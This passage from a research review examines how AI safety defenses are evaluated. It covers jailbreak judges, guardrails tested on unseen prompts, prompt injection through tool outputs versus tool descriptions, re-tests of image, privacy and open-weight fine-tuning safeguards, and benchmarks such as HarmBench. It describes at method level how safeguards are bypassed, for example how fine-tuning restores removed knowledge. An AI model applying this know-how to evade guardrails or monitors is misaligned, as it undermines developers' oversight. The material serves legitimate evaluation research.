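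These errors changed which attack looked strongest. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a request, had the highest ASR. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. Best-of-N gives the judge up to 10,000 chances per request to flag a harmless response by mistake.

The title exaggerates how often judges are wrong in an ordinary test, because the screening removed the easy cases. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, of which 900 are obvious refusals and 100 look harmful, but only 22 of those 100 are harmful. A judge that labels all the refusals correctly and the other 100 at random would be right about 950 times, or 95% of the time. But it would count about 50 responses as successes, giving an ASR of about 5% when the true rate is 2.2%. The high overall accuracy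 in earlier studies and the near-random accuracy here can therefore both be correct, and the ASR depends heavily on the difficult responses.

Judges with similar training may make similar mistakes, so the responses that StrongREJECT's judge misclassified were probably harder than average for the other four judges. The screening also excluded harmful responses that StrongREJECT's judge missed, so the study provides little evidence of how often judges make defenses look too good.

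Requiring several judges to agree is a limited remedy. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for jailbreaks spread over several messages, rescored attacks by counting a success only if three judges agreed. The attack success rate (ASR) fell most for two attacks whose own papers had used permissive yes-or-no judges. If the original judge is one of the three, this rule can only lower the ASR or leave it unchanged, so how much the ASR fell for each attack relative to the others is more informative than the fact that it fell. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. For some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

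Comparing judges on stored responses can also be unfair. Nguyen and colleagues point out that some attacks stop as soon as their own judge reports a success, so the attack's judge has already influenced which responses a second judge scores.

Researchers also have to decide how reliably an attack must work. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes an experiment on five open models in which an attack prompt had to pass between one and ten evaluations. The paper includes the required number of passes in its definition of attack success rate (ASR), because the rate can fall sharply as that number rises. For example, a prompt that works 80% of the time has only about an 11% chance of working ten times in a row. A paper that requires repeated success could therefore report the opposite result to one that accepts any success.

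### Prompts that a guardrail may not have seen

Guardrail developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten public guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. A guardrail classified a prompt correctly if it blocked a harmful one or allowed a harmless one. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guardrail overall, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. Young's table comparing the two scores covers nine of the ten guardrails, and all nine did worse on the new prompts.

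The two sets differed in their share of harmless prompts as well as in novelty. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that allowed almost everything would score much higher on the public set than on the new one, even if it recognized the same share of harmful prompts in both.

Young also reports each guardrail's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts across both sets, which is enough to estimate the effect of novelty on harmful prompts alone. The last two columns below are ranges because the results don't show how many of the 10 new harmless prompts each guardrail got right. (The calculation uses the study's stated totals, although its list of sources adds up to 100 more prompts.)

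| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts blocked | Harmful new prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90% to 91% | 29% to 36% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32% to 34% | 24% to 32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21% to 22% | 19% to 27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49% to 51% | 46% to 53% |

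Qwen3Guard's drop remains, at between 53 and 62 points. But LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent drop of 26 points came almost entirely from the different mix of prompts, since it blocked only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young highlights as having the smallest gap, may have had no gap on harmful prompts. The data therefore support a large effect for Qwen3Guard, but not Young's conclusion that every guardrail did substantially worse on unseen attacks.

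Young acknowledges that even Qwen3Guard's drop doesn't prove that it had trained on the public prompts. The new prompts came from the study, and most presented a request in a professional setting such as business or research. They may have been harder. Some labels are also debatable. One prompt that Young presents as hard to detect asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guardrail could reasonably allow it.

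A second experiment in the same study changed only the instructions given to the guardrails. Young tested five guardrails on the same 1,445 prompts under seven sets of instructions, mostly the standard wording for different guardrails. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by 1.0 point, while ShieldGemma-2B's varied by 20.7 points, from 48.6% with generic instructions to 69.3% with instructions designed for another product. LlamaGuard-3-1B stayed close to 59% with both, so it beat ShieldGemma-2B by about 11 points with the generic instructions and lost by about 10 with the other product's. A paper that used either guardrail as a baseline could have made it look better or worse by choosing the instructions.

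### Where the attack enters

The text an AI agent reads includes the results its tools return and the descriptions of what each tool does. An attacker who controls a tool can hide instructions in either, but benchmarks often test only one. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this choice matters.

One experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent ordinary tasks while an attacker tries to make it do something else. It tested 13 models on the benchmark's four task suites, which cover banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. Each matched pair of tests had the same user task, attacker's goal, tools and rule for success, and the malicious text was byte-for-byte identical. The only difference was whether that text appeared in a tool's output or in that tool's description.

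Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed rank order between the two tests, with a 95% interval from 39.7% to 52.6%. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half the pairs would change order by chance, so a model's position in one test barely predicted its position in the other. The share of pairs that changed order ranged from 38.5% to 57.7% across the four suites.

Some models' ASR depended heavily on where the text was placed. Gemini-3-Flash had an average ASR of 8.8% when the text was in the tool's output and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9% for outputs and 6.8% for descriptions. GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attempts through tool outputs but had an average ASR of 29.4% through descriptions, so testing only tool outputs would have missed this weakness.

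Most models had no such large hidden weakness. Sakib and colleagues compared each model's ASR through tool outputs with the higher of its ASRs on the two tests. The mean difference was 9.1 points, but the median was only 1.4, and the mean fell to 2.1 without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. The ranking was also more stable for a buyer who cares about a model's worst result. Only 15 of the 78 pairs (19.2%, rather than 44.9%) changed order between the tool-output test and a ranking by worst result.

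The same choice affected conclusions about defenses, which Sakib and colleagues tested with three models on the banking tasks.

| Defense | ASR through tool output | ASR through tool description | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Marking outside text with delimiters | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Withholding tools from the agent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

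Repeating the user's request cut the attack success rate by more than 40% when attacks came through tool outputs, and the agent completed more of its ordinary tasks. It didn't help against attacks through tool descriptions, so a paper that tested only tool outputs would make the defense look successful. Withholding tools stopped every attack through both routes, but the agent completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as before.

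The experiment covers only two places where an attack can enter and mainly one style of malicious text. Some of its cells are small, with as few as 25 attempts, but the overall result doesn't depend on any one cell. Across all 6,830 attempts, a statistical model fit far better when it allowed the effect of moving the text to differ between AI models.

### Which component refused

When a system with a guardrail refuses a harmful request, either the guardrail blocked it or the model behind the guardrail declined to answer. Papers usually report one attack success rate (ASR) for the whole system and credit the guardrail with any improvement. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, August 2026) worked out how many of the refusals came from the guardrail.

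Their counting method is simple. When the guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never receives the request, so the same request can't produce both a block and a refusal by the model. They counted the responses that exactly matched the fixed message, then used a judge to find refusals among the rest. With G blocks and M refusals by the model, the guardrail's share is

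share = G / (G + M)

They could do this with stored responses, without rerunning any attacks. Exact matching matters because a search for similar wording would count some of the model's own refusals as blocks.

They put the guardrail WildGuard in front of two open models and sent each one 100 harmful requests in each of two disguised forms. When the guardrail read the disguised text, as it would in a deployed system, it blocked 28 to 30 requests in each set, and the models refused another 34 to 44. Its share of the refusals was therefore 41% to 45%. When the test gave the guardrail the plain request behind the disguise, it blocked 98 of 100 and its share rose to 99%. (The 0% in the title comes from tests in which none of the harmful text reached the guardrail.)

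The guardrail, models, requests and judge were the same in both versions, but the attack success rate fell from 25–48% to 1%. A deployed guardrail can't get this result, because an attacker doesn't supply the plain request along with the disguised one.

The model might have refused some of the requests that the guardrail blocked anyway, so the guardrail's share of refusals can overstate the harm it prevents. In one set, the guardrail blocked 28 requests but lowered the ASR by only 9 points. Across the four sets, it lowered the ASR by 9 to 20 points when it read the disguised text and by 38 to 59 points when it read the plain request. The unrealistic test with the plain request therefore made the guardrail's benefit look about 2.5 to 6 times as large as it was.

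How much this mistake matters depends on how the defense works. ECSO, which checks a model's answer and can write a new one, appeared to lower the ASR by 8 to 38 points when the test supplied the plain request. Without the plain request, none of its effects was statistically significant. A third defense, SemanticSmooth, had about the same ASR in both tests, because it paraphrases the prompt and doesn't need to recognize the original request. A comparison that supplied the plain request would therefore have favored the guardrail over SemanticSmooth.

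Zhang and colleagues predicted that the plain request would help ECSO mainly by making harm easier to detect. They supplied the request to one step at a time and found that it made no significant difference in the detection step. Most of the effect came from the step that writes the new answer, where the model was now answering the plain request. The model was more likely to refuse that request, so the test no longer measured the disguised attack.

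Released test code makes this error easy because it often stores the plain request and the disguised version together. The most widely used benchmark of the relevant type puts them in neighboring fields of the same record, with no label showing which one the attacker sends. ECSO's reference code builds every step from a single prompt field, so it cannot distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded. Someone who adapts the code faithfully can unintentionally give the defense the plain request. The program will still run, and the only sign of the error will be an impressive result.

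This is evidence that the error is easy to make, but it doesn't show that the error is common. Zhang and colleagues examined four other released test programs and found no published number that the error had inflated. The only actual case they found was in their own tests of ECSO.

### How these effects compare with claimed gains

Papers often claim very large gains over having no defense. Young cites a claim that WildGuard reduced successful jailbreaks from 80% to 2.4%. Few of the testing choices in these experiments changed a result that much, so a sound test with somewhat different settings would probably still find a benefit. The main exceptions are choosing a bad entry point for the attack and testing the guardrail on the plain request.

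Claimed leads over existing defenses are usually smaller. Young mentions BingoGuard, a guardrail that reportedly did 4.3% better than earlier ones on a public test. TERM's average lead over Surgical on Gemma-2 was about 10 points. Mazeika and colleagues claimed a larger lead for R2D2, a training method that gave their model an ASR of 5.9% against GCG, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. But R2D2 uses GCG during training, and its advantage was smaller against attacks that work differently.

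These claims aren't a representative sample, but they show roughly how much testing choices can change a result. Switching chat templates changed GCG's success rate by 8 points, and different instructions changed one guardrail's accuracy by more than 20 points. If two defenses in separate papers differ by 5 or 10 points, differences in the tests could easily explain the whole gap. When one paper tests both defenses with the same code, template and response length, much of the effect should cancel out. The choice of judge, where the attack enters and which text the guardrail reads are still a problem, because they affected some models or defenses much more than others.

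The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their existence, because most of the experiments cover few models. The tests of code settings used one attack and one model at a time, the study of human labels used four models, and the study of guardrail credit used two for its main result. Sakib and colleagues tested 13 models, but two models accounted for most of the average hidden risk. A missing system message lowered GCG's score by 30 points on Llama-3.1-8B, but it might make little difference to another attack or model. The experiments also mostly changed one setting at a time, so they can't show whether several small differences between two papers would add up or cancel out.

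## What happened when published defenses were tested again

A re-test of a published defense can have three outcomes. The outcome is a failed reproduction if other researchers repeat the paper's tests and don't get the reported number. It is a missed weakness if they get roughly that number, but the defense fails under conditions the paper didn't test. It is a confirmed claim if the defense does about as well as reported, even when they try hard to break it.

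Most of the well-known failures are weaknesses that the original tests missed, and every number in those papers may still be correct. Failed reproductions, which suggest a mistake in the code or the write-up, are less common, partly because re-testers usually start with the authors' own code and trained models, which tend to produce the published numbers.

Among the prominent cases, SABRE comes closest to a failed reproduction. It is a defense for image classifiers that a leading security conference accepted in 2024. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found a bug in the code that SABRE's authors used to test it. After Carlini corrected one line, the classifier's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The authors then revised SABRE three times, and Carlini broke each new version by changing no more than one line. Anyone who ran the original code would presumably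 have got the published number, so SABRE counts as a failed reproduction only if the standard is the test its authors meant to run, rather than the one they actually ran.

### Image classifiers in 2018 and 2020

Defenses against adversarial examples have the longest record of re-tests. These examples are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers measure a defense by its robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly.

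Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defenses from one 2018 conference under the threat model stated in each paper. They broke six completely and one partly, and could not disprove the claims for the other two. For one of the seven, the published result was reproducible, but the original test had missed a weakness. This defense combined a new way of encoding colors with adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, and its reported accuracy under attack was 80%. Athalye and colleagues also got 80% with the original attack, but only 30% with a stronger one. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so the new encoding had made the classifier easier to attack.

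The original results already contained a warning sign. Attackers who couldn't see inside the model had reduced its accuracy to 67%, while attackers with full access had only reduced it to 80%. Attackers with full access can always ignore the extra information, so their best attack must be at least as strong as the best attack without it, and the 80% figure had to be too high.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost none of the defenses in a 2017 set had been tested against adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in a 2018 set. They then attacked 13 newer defenses from three leading conferences. Nearly all of the 13 papers had included an adaptive attack, but every defense did worse under the new attacks than its paper claimed. Twelve of the teams agreed that the new attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

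Tramèr and colleagues found that many of the original adaptive attacks were barely adapted to the defenses they were meant to test. For example, authors often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without considering how to change it for their own. A count of papers that include an adaptive attack, such as the count of backdoor papers, is therefore weaker evidence of thorough testing.

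A broken defense can still provide some robustness. One of the 13 defenses came in two versions, and the re-test reduced the robust accuracy of one from 30% to 11% and of the other from 55% to 37%. But most of the other defenses were no better than a baseline model once Tramèr and colleagues had attacked them properly.

### When the comparison itself was at fault

Re-tests of image defenses mainly corrected the results reported for those defenses. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) also found that earlier papers on privacy defenses had measured the wrong quantity and compared their methods with a weak baseline.

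The defenses in their study are meant to stop membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. That knowledge alone can be harmful. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, showing that someone's record was in the data would reveal their diagnosis.

Researchers usually measure leakage by the share of training records that an attacker correctly identifies while wrongly accusing only 0.1% of the records that weren't in the training data. This is an average over the whole dataset. Aerni and colleagues show what it can hide with a deliberately absurd "defense" that announces whether one particular person's record was in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. With n training records, its average leakage is

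1 / n

If a defense gives one person in a dataset of 50,000 records no privacy and fully protects everyone else, the average exposure is 0.002%, which looks almost perfectly private. Adding more people to the dataset would lower the average without helping that person.

Ordinary models have a milder version of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of the small color pictures in CIFAR-10, to calculate the leakage for each picture separately. Average leakage, the usual measure, was about 4%, but an attacker could identify the most exposed picture 99.9% of the time. Pictures with wrong labels or unusual content, such as a boat on land, were especially exposed.

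Nobody can afford to train 20,000 models for every defense. Aerni and colleagues instead trained 64 for each one and measured the leakage for 500 test pictures, called canaries, that they had designed to resemble the most exposed ones. They also adapted the attack where a defense called for it. The table gives the average leakage under the standard attack, then the leakage for the canaries. (SimCLR and MoCo are two versions of one approach, which learns mainly from unlabeled pictures.)

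| Method | Average leakage | Leakage for the most exposed pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| DFKD | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| MoCo | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SimCLR | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| DP-SGD, first setting | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
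| DP-SGD, second setting | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| DP-SGD, third setting | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |

Among the six defenses listed above DP-SGD, DFKD had the lowest average leakage and SELENA had the highest. For the most exposed pictures, DFKD was the second worst, while SELENA was in the better half. Aerni and colleagues used the same attack in both columns for DFKD and RelaxLoss, so the large increases for those two defenses came entirely from testing different pictures. The increase for HAMP came partly from a better attack.

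DFKD trains its final model only on synthetic pictures. Some earlier papers argued that such methods protect privacy because the synthetic pictures don't look like the private ones, but Aerni and colleagues knew of no previous test of DFKD against membership inference.

The weak baseline was DP-SGD, a training method that adds random noise so that no single record can affect the model much. It comes with a mathematical guarantee, whose strength depends on a number called ε (epsilon). If the attacker wrongly accuses 0.1% of outsiders, the guarantee limits the leakage for every record to about

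e^ε × 0.1%

With ε = 1, the limit is about 0.27%. But a strong guarantee needs a lot of noise, which makes the model less accurate. Earlier papers generally compared their methods, which had no guarantee, with DP-SGD with an ε of up to about 8. The evaluations of the five approaches included no version of DP-SGD with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the new methods looked far more useful.

The comparison was unfair because only DP-SGD had to meet a privacy guarantee, which greatly reduced its accuracy. The guarantee was also almost uninformative about this kind of leakage, since the formula gives a limit far above 100% at ε = 8. Aerni and colleagues dropped the requirement and tuned improved versions of DP-SGD for accuracy. The resulting ε was in the thousands or higher, which guarantees nothing in practice. But DP-SGD now matched the accuracy of HAMP, the best of the six methods at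 limiting leakage for the most exposed pictures, with about a tenth of HAMP's leakage for those pictures.

Correcting only one of the two faults would have left part of the ranking wrong. DFKD still had less average leakage and slightly higher accuracy than the second DP-SGD setting. It did clearly worse only when leakage was measured on the most exposed pictures. For HAMP, RelaxLoss and MoCo, tuning the baseline was enough to correct the ranking, because DP-SGD's first setting had less average leakage at nearly the same accuracy.

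DP-SGD lost its advantage at its third setting, where it reached 91.8% accuracy but leaked 63.2%. SELENA was more accurate and leaked less, but neither would be acceptable for sensitive data. Aerni and colleagues suspect that no method can protect unusual records at very high accuracy, because a model may have to memorize rare pictures to classify similar ones correctly.

The study used only one dataset. Its attacks on SimCLR and MoCo assumed that the attacker could see inside the model, while its attacks on the other methods did not. Aerni and colleagues developed special attacks for some of the defenses but used a standard one on DP-SGD, because they knew of no better attack in this setting. A future attack could reduce DP-SGD's lead, though it would have to be about ten times as effective to eliminate its lead over HAMP.

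HAMP, RelaxLoss and SELENA are cases of missed weaknesses. Each still looks fairly private in the standard test, and the leakage appears only when someone measures it for the most exposed records. DFKD and the two methods that learn from unlabeled pictures don't fit any of the three outcomes well, because no earlier result of this kind existed to confirm or refute.

### Safeguards that should survive further training

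Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. This extra training, called fine-tuning, can easily stop the model from refusing harmful requests, so several teams have tried to build safeguards that still work afterward. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one called TAR and described it as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks its authors considered. A model protected by another safeguard, RepNoise, reportedly still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

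Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested both defenses using the models originally released with them. They exactly replicated the published RepNoise results as long as they kept the training examples in their original order. They then shuffled the examples and ran each test five times. At two of the three training settings, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one without a safeguard.

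The same thing happened with TAR. TAR is meant to remove knowledge useful for making weapons, which the researchers measured with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets about 25% right. They repeated three fine-tuning tests from the original paper five times each, and the published scores were within the range of the new ones. But in all three tests, the most successful run brought the model's score on the biology questions back above 60%, close to its score before TAR.

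Both results are weaknesses that the original tests missed, and RepNoise is an unusually clear example. Its original test had no randomness, which made it perfectly reproducible but hid the failure. If one fine-tuning run in five breaks a safeguard, there is an 80% chance that a paper's single reported run won't show the failure. An attacker who tries five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

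TAR's original paper had also averaged over attacks in a way that favored the safeguard. It reported the mean result for 28 "adversaries", but these were all forms of fine-tuning, and 20 of them used the same data with different settings. A common, cheaper form of fine-tuning largely defeated TAR, as the original authors themselves had found, but it accounted for only 2 of the 28. Suppose that 26 attacks leave the score at 25% and two raise it to 60%. The mean is

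(26 × 25 + 2 × 60) / 28 = 27.5%

This looks almost like guessing, although an attacker would simply use one of the two that work.

Qi and colleagues also questioned whether these safeguards remove knowledge at all, as unlearning methods aim to do. If a model had lost some knowledge, training it on unrelated material shouldn't bring that knowledge back. But RepNoise largely lost its effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The TAR model's score also largely recovered when they trained it only on material that TAR was supposed to leave alone. The safeguards had apparently made the knowledge harder to reach without deleting it.

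Without any further training, one version of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP when the researchers asked the questions in the standard format, but more than 45% when they used the model's normal chat format and read its whole answer. A later version no longer had this weakness, but it performed worse on harmless biology questions because it overreacted to them.

Similar results exist for other unlearning methods. Qi and colleagues point to a study by Łucki and colleagues that reached much the same conclusion at about the same time, and Nasr and colleagues list six studies from 2024 as examples of unlearning methods failing later tests.

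Two papers from 2026 continue the criticism. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* finds, as its title states, that simple attacks can work against these defenses. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a standard, because someone who runs a model on their own computer can often manipulate it with less effort without changing it. This objection has less force against papers that clearly limited their claims to fine-tuning, as those on RepNoise and TAR partly did. It matters more to a developer deciding whether a model is safe to publish, since nobody can limit what attackers do with it afterward.

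### Jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team from several AI labs, re-tested 12 defenses for language models. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but the team found rates above 90% for most of them. The original papers missed these weaknesses too, because they had relied on fixed lists of attacks or on weaker automated attacks.

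A 2026 re-test of a single defense had a similar but less extreme result. The JBShield paper had reported an ASR of 0% in some settings for its defense, which looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) measured an average ASR of 46.2% across five configurations on one model, and 53.4% in the worst configuration. They also built a new defense, RTV, and attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing.

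RTV was initially tested better than JBShield, since Derya and Sunar included an attack designed for their own defense. But so did nearly all the papers proposing the 13 image defenses that later failed. Until somebody else attacks RTV, its 7% result is roughly as well supported as theirs were before the re-test.

### Defenses that held

Both claims that held up in 2018 were for forms of adversarial training. One method kept a robust accuracy of 47%, and the other kept 15%, against a claim of 16%. Athalye and colleagues note that the second claim was lower than most because its authors had already used a strong attack on their own defense. A paper that reports an unimpressive number after a serious attempt to break its method may therefore be more trustworthy than one that reports a near-perfect score.

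Adversarial training has held up for years. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, makes them less accurate on ordinary images and doesn't protect against types of attack absent from the training. Other defenses have also held up because they come with mathematical proofs that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. These guarantees hold by construction, but they usually cover only changes well below the size people would notice.

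Both defenses protect image classifiers, and only against changes that someone can define precisely in advance, such as altering each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. Jailbreaks have no comparable limit, since an attacker can write any text. The results for images therefore give little reason to expect that similar methods would protect language models equally well.

### Whether the re-tests exaggerate the problem

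Defenders of the original papers can object that re-testers use far more resources than real attackers, and this is a fair description of the 12-defense study. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They argue that a defense isn't secure if an attacker can break it in a day with a group of ordinary graphics processors. But a defense that adds a day of work to every attack could still be worth having for a company mainly worried about casual misuse.

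The objection is much weaker for the open-weight safeguards, which Qi and colleagues broke by repeating the original tests a few times, as any attacker could. It doesn't apply to the bug in SABRE or to the privacy study's finding about which pictures are most exposed. One way to settle the matter is to measure a defense at several levels of attacker strength, as *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) did for nine image defenses. A buyer can't use a single attack success rate, measured with an attacker who has almost unlimited resources, to judge how much protection a defense gives against a weaker one.

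A more serious objection is that researchers may choose defenses they expect to break and publish only when they succeed. Suppose half of all defenses would fail a retest, and researchers publish 90% of the failures but only 10% of the passes. Then 90% of the published retests would report a failure. Some of the studies are more open to this bias than others.

| Re-test | How the researchers chose the defenses | Result |
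|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | All the methods at one conference that claimed to resist attackers with full access, except those with proofs | 7 of 9 failed at least partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues | One for each distinct idea, from three conferences | 13 of 13 failed at least partly |
| Aerni and colleagues | Five different approaches, leaving out some that others had already broken | All 5 leaked heavily |
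| Qi and colleagues | Two with clearly stated threat models | Both failed |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 that cover a wide range of techniques | None was robust |
| Carlini; Derya and Sunar | One defense each | Both failed |

Re-tests of a single defense are the most exposed to selective reporting, because a researcher who tried to break JBShield and failed might never have written a paper about it. The 2018 study is the least exposed, since it covered nearly every defense that met a fixed description. If its nine methods were a random sample of such defenses, the 95% interval for the share that fail would run from about 45% to 94%. Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 more freely, but they state that they reported every defense they had initially selected. They expected one of the 13 to survive because its authors seemed to have done everything right.

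Croce and Hein (2020) tested the broadest sample in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, running one standard set of attacks on more than 50 models from recent papers. All but one had lower robust accuracy than originally reported, often by more than 10%. With this many models, they are unlikely to have just picked the weakest. Croce and Hein say they identified several broken defenses, but a defense can have lower accuracy than reported without being broken.

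Their standard attacks also missed some failures. Four of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested in 2020 went through the same set of attacks. The standard attacks only partly succeeded against two of them, but attacks designed for each defense broke both completely. The broad sample therefore probably understates how many defenses would fail, although the small, hand-picked samples may overstate it.

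There is strong evidence that papers on image defenses published up to 2020 usually overstated robustness. The evidence is weaker for language-model defenses, because nobody has yet re-tested a random sample of them. The results of Nasr and colleagues can't be used to rank the 12 defenses, because they followed each original paper's approach to testing and the resulting attack success rates (ASRs) aren't comparable. If a new defense has a reported ASR near zero and no outside test, these studies are a good reason to doubt the number, but they don't show that its true ASR is 90% or that it would do worse than a rival nobody has re-tested.

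## What shared benchmarks reveal and miss

Re-tests can show that a defense is weaker than its paper claimed, but they rarely show which of two defenses is better. That comparison requires running both against the same attacks, on the same models and with the same judge. Shared benchmarks do this for many methods at once, so they fill large parts of the evaluation grid.

RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues started in 2020, set the precedent for image classifiers. It tests classifiers with one standard set of attacks, ranks them on a public leaderboard, and lowers a classifier's score if someone finds a stronger attack. It accepts only kinds of defense that the standard attacks can test properly.

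### HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench to replace the incompatible test setups they found in earlier papers on automated attacks. Of its 510 harmful behaviors, 110 include an image and 400 are text only. The text behaviors consist of 200 ordinary requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text and 100 "contextual" requests, which come with background material such as a profile of the person the attacker wants to deceive.

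HarmBench includes contextual requests because a search engine can already answer many of the requests in older lists. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of three lists. The searches found answers to 10 of the requests from AdvBench, 11 of those from MaliciousInstruct and none of HarmBench's contextual requests.

HarmBench fixes the response length at 512 tokens and has the model always pick its most likely next word. For most requests, the judge counts an attempt as a success if the model clearly tries to comply, even if its answer is wrong. Otherwise, an incompetent model would look safe. For copyright requests, an attempt counts only if the response contains the copyrighted text itself.

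Mazeika and colleagues also split the behaviors into 100 for validation and 410 for testing. Researchers may tune an attack or defense on the validation behaviors, but not on the test behaviors or on reworded versions of them. The test behaviors are public, however, so the benchmark relies on researchers to follow this rule.

The 2024 comparison covered 18 attack methods and 33 models and defenses. Every attack did badly on at least one model, and no model did well against all the attacks. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones in the same family.

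R2D2, the defense that uses the GCG attack during training, had one of the most uneven results. Mazeika and colleagues built it from the same base model as Zephyr 7B, which was not trained to avoid harmful answers. GCG succeeded 69.5% of the time on Zephyr but only 5.5% on R2D2. TAP, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded 66.5% of the time on Zephyr and still 60.8% on R2D2. Llama 2 7B Chat had the opposite pattern, as GCG succeeded 32.5% of the time and TAP 9.3%. It did better than R2D2 against 10 of the 16 text attacks and worse against the other 6, which include GCG and all search for effective strings of tokens.

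R2D2's compliance also depended on the kind of request. With no attack, it complied with 1% of the ordinary requests and 48% of the contextual ones. A benchmark with only ordinary requests, like most earlier lists, would not have shown this difference.

HarmBench's main table for text covers 29 models and 16 attacks, but 76 of its 464 cells are empty. Most of the empty cells are for closed models, since many of the attacks need access to a model's internals.

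These gaps distort the averages at the bottom of the table. GCG's average ASR of 54.3% covers 19 open models. A version of TAP that reuses prompts developed on GPT-4 averages 48.3%, but across all 29 models, including three versions of Claude on which it almost never worked. On the 19 models tested with both attacks, TAP averages 53.6%, which cuts GCG's lead from 6 points to 0.7.

Standard conditions can also weaken some methods more than others. Several attacks originally used closed models to write or score prompts. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues replaced those models with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, and they acknowledge that this can make the attacks less effective.

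HarmBench is also of little use to developers of filters such as Sieve. It focuses on defenses built into the model, although the Claude and Gemini models it tested also had filters that couldn't be switched off. Nearly all of its 33 entries are existing models, several with no specific safety training, and R2D2 is the only new defense.

### Later comparisons of defenses

Four later projects tested defenses more directly. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared guardrails on security, efficiency and usefulness. PandaGuard (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers far more models, and *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the most defenses. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Security Cube, which adds measures such as how consistently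 an attack works and how much a defense slows the model down.

| Project | Attacks | Defenses | Models used to test defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail study | 9 | 13 versions of 9 guardrails | 2 |
| PandaGuard | 19 | 9 | 49 |
| TeleAI-Safety | 19 | 29 | 1 |
| Security Cube | 13 | 5 | 2 |

TeleAI-Safety's table of attacks and defenses has no blanks, but all 551 results are for Vicuna-7B, an old open model. The project tested 14 models without added defenses. Filling the table for all 14 would take 7,714 results, and some of the defenses need access to model internals, which closed models don't provide.

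Security Cube has the clearest evidence that a defense's rank depends on the attack. Xu and colleagues report the defense success rate, the proportion by which a defense reduces the ASR:

defense success rate = (ASR without the defense − ASR with it) / ASR without the defense

The table gives this rate for five of the 13 attacks on the model Mistral-7B, with each defense's rank in brackets. SelfReminder adds a safety reminder to the model's instructions, and Llama Guard is a separate classifier. Hidden State Guard checks the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful prompt. Aligner rewrites answers, and CircuitBreaker retrains the model.

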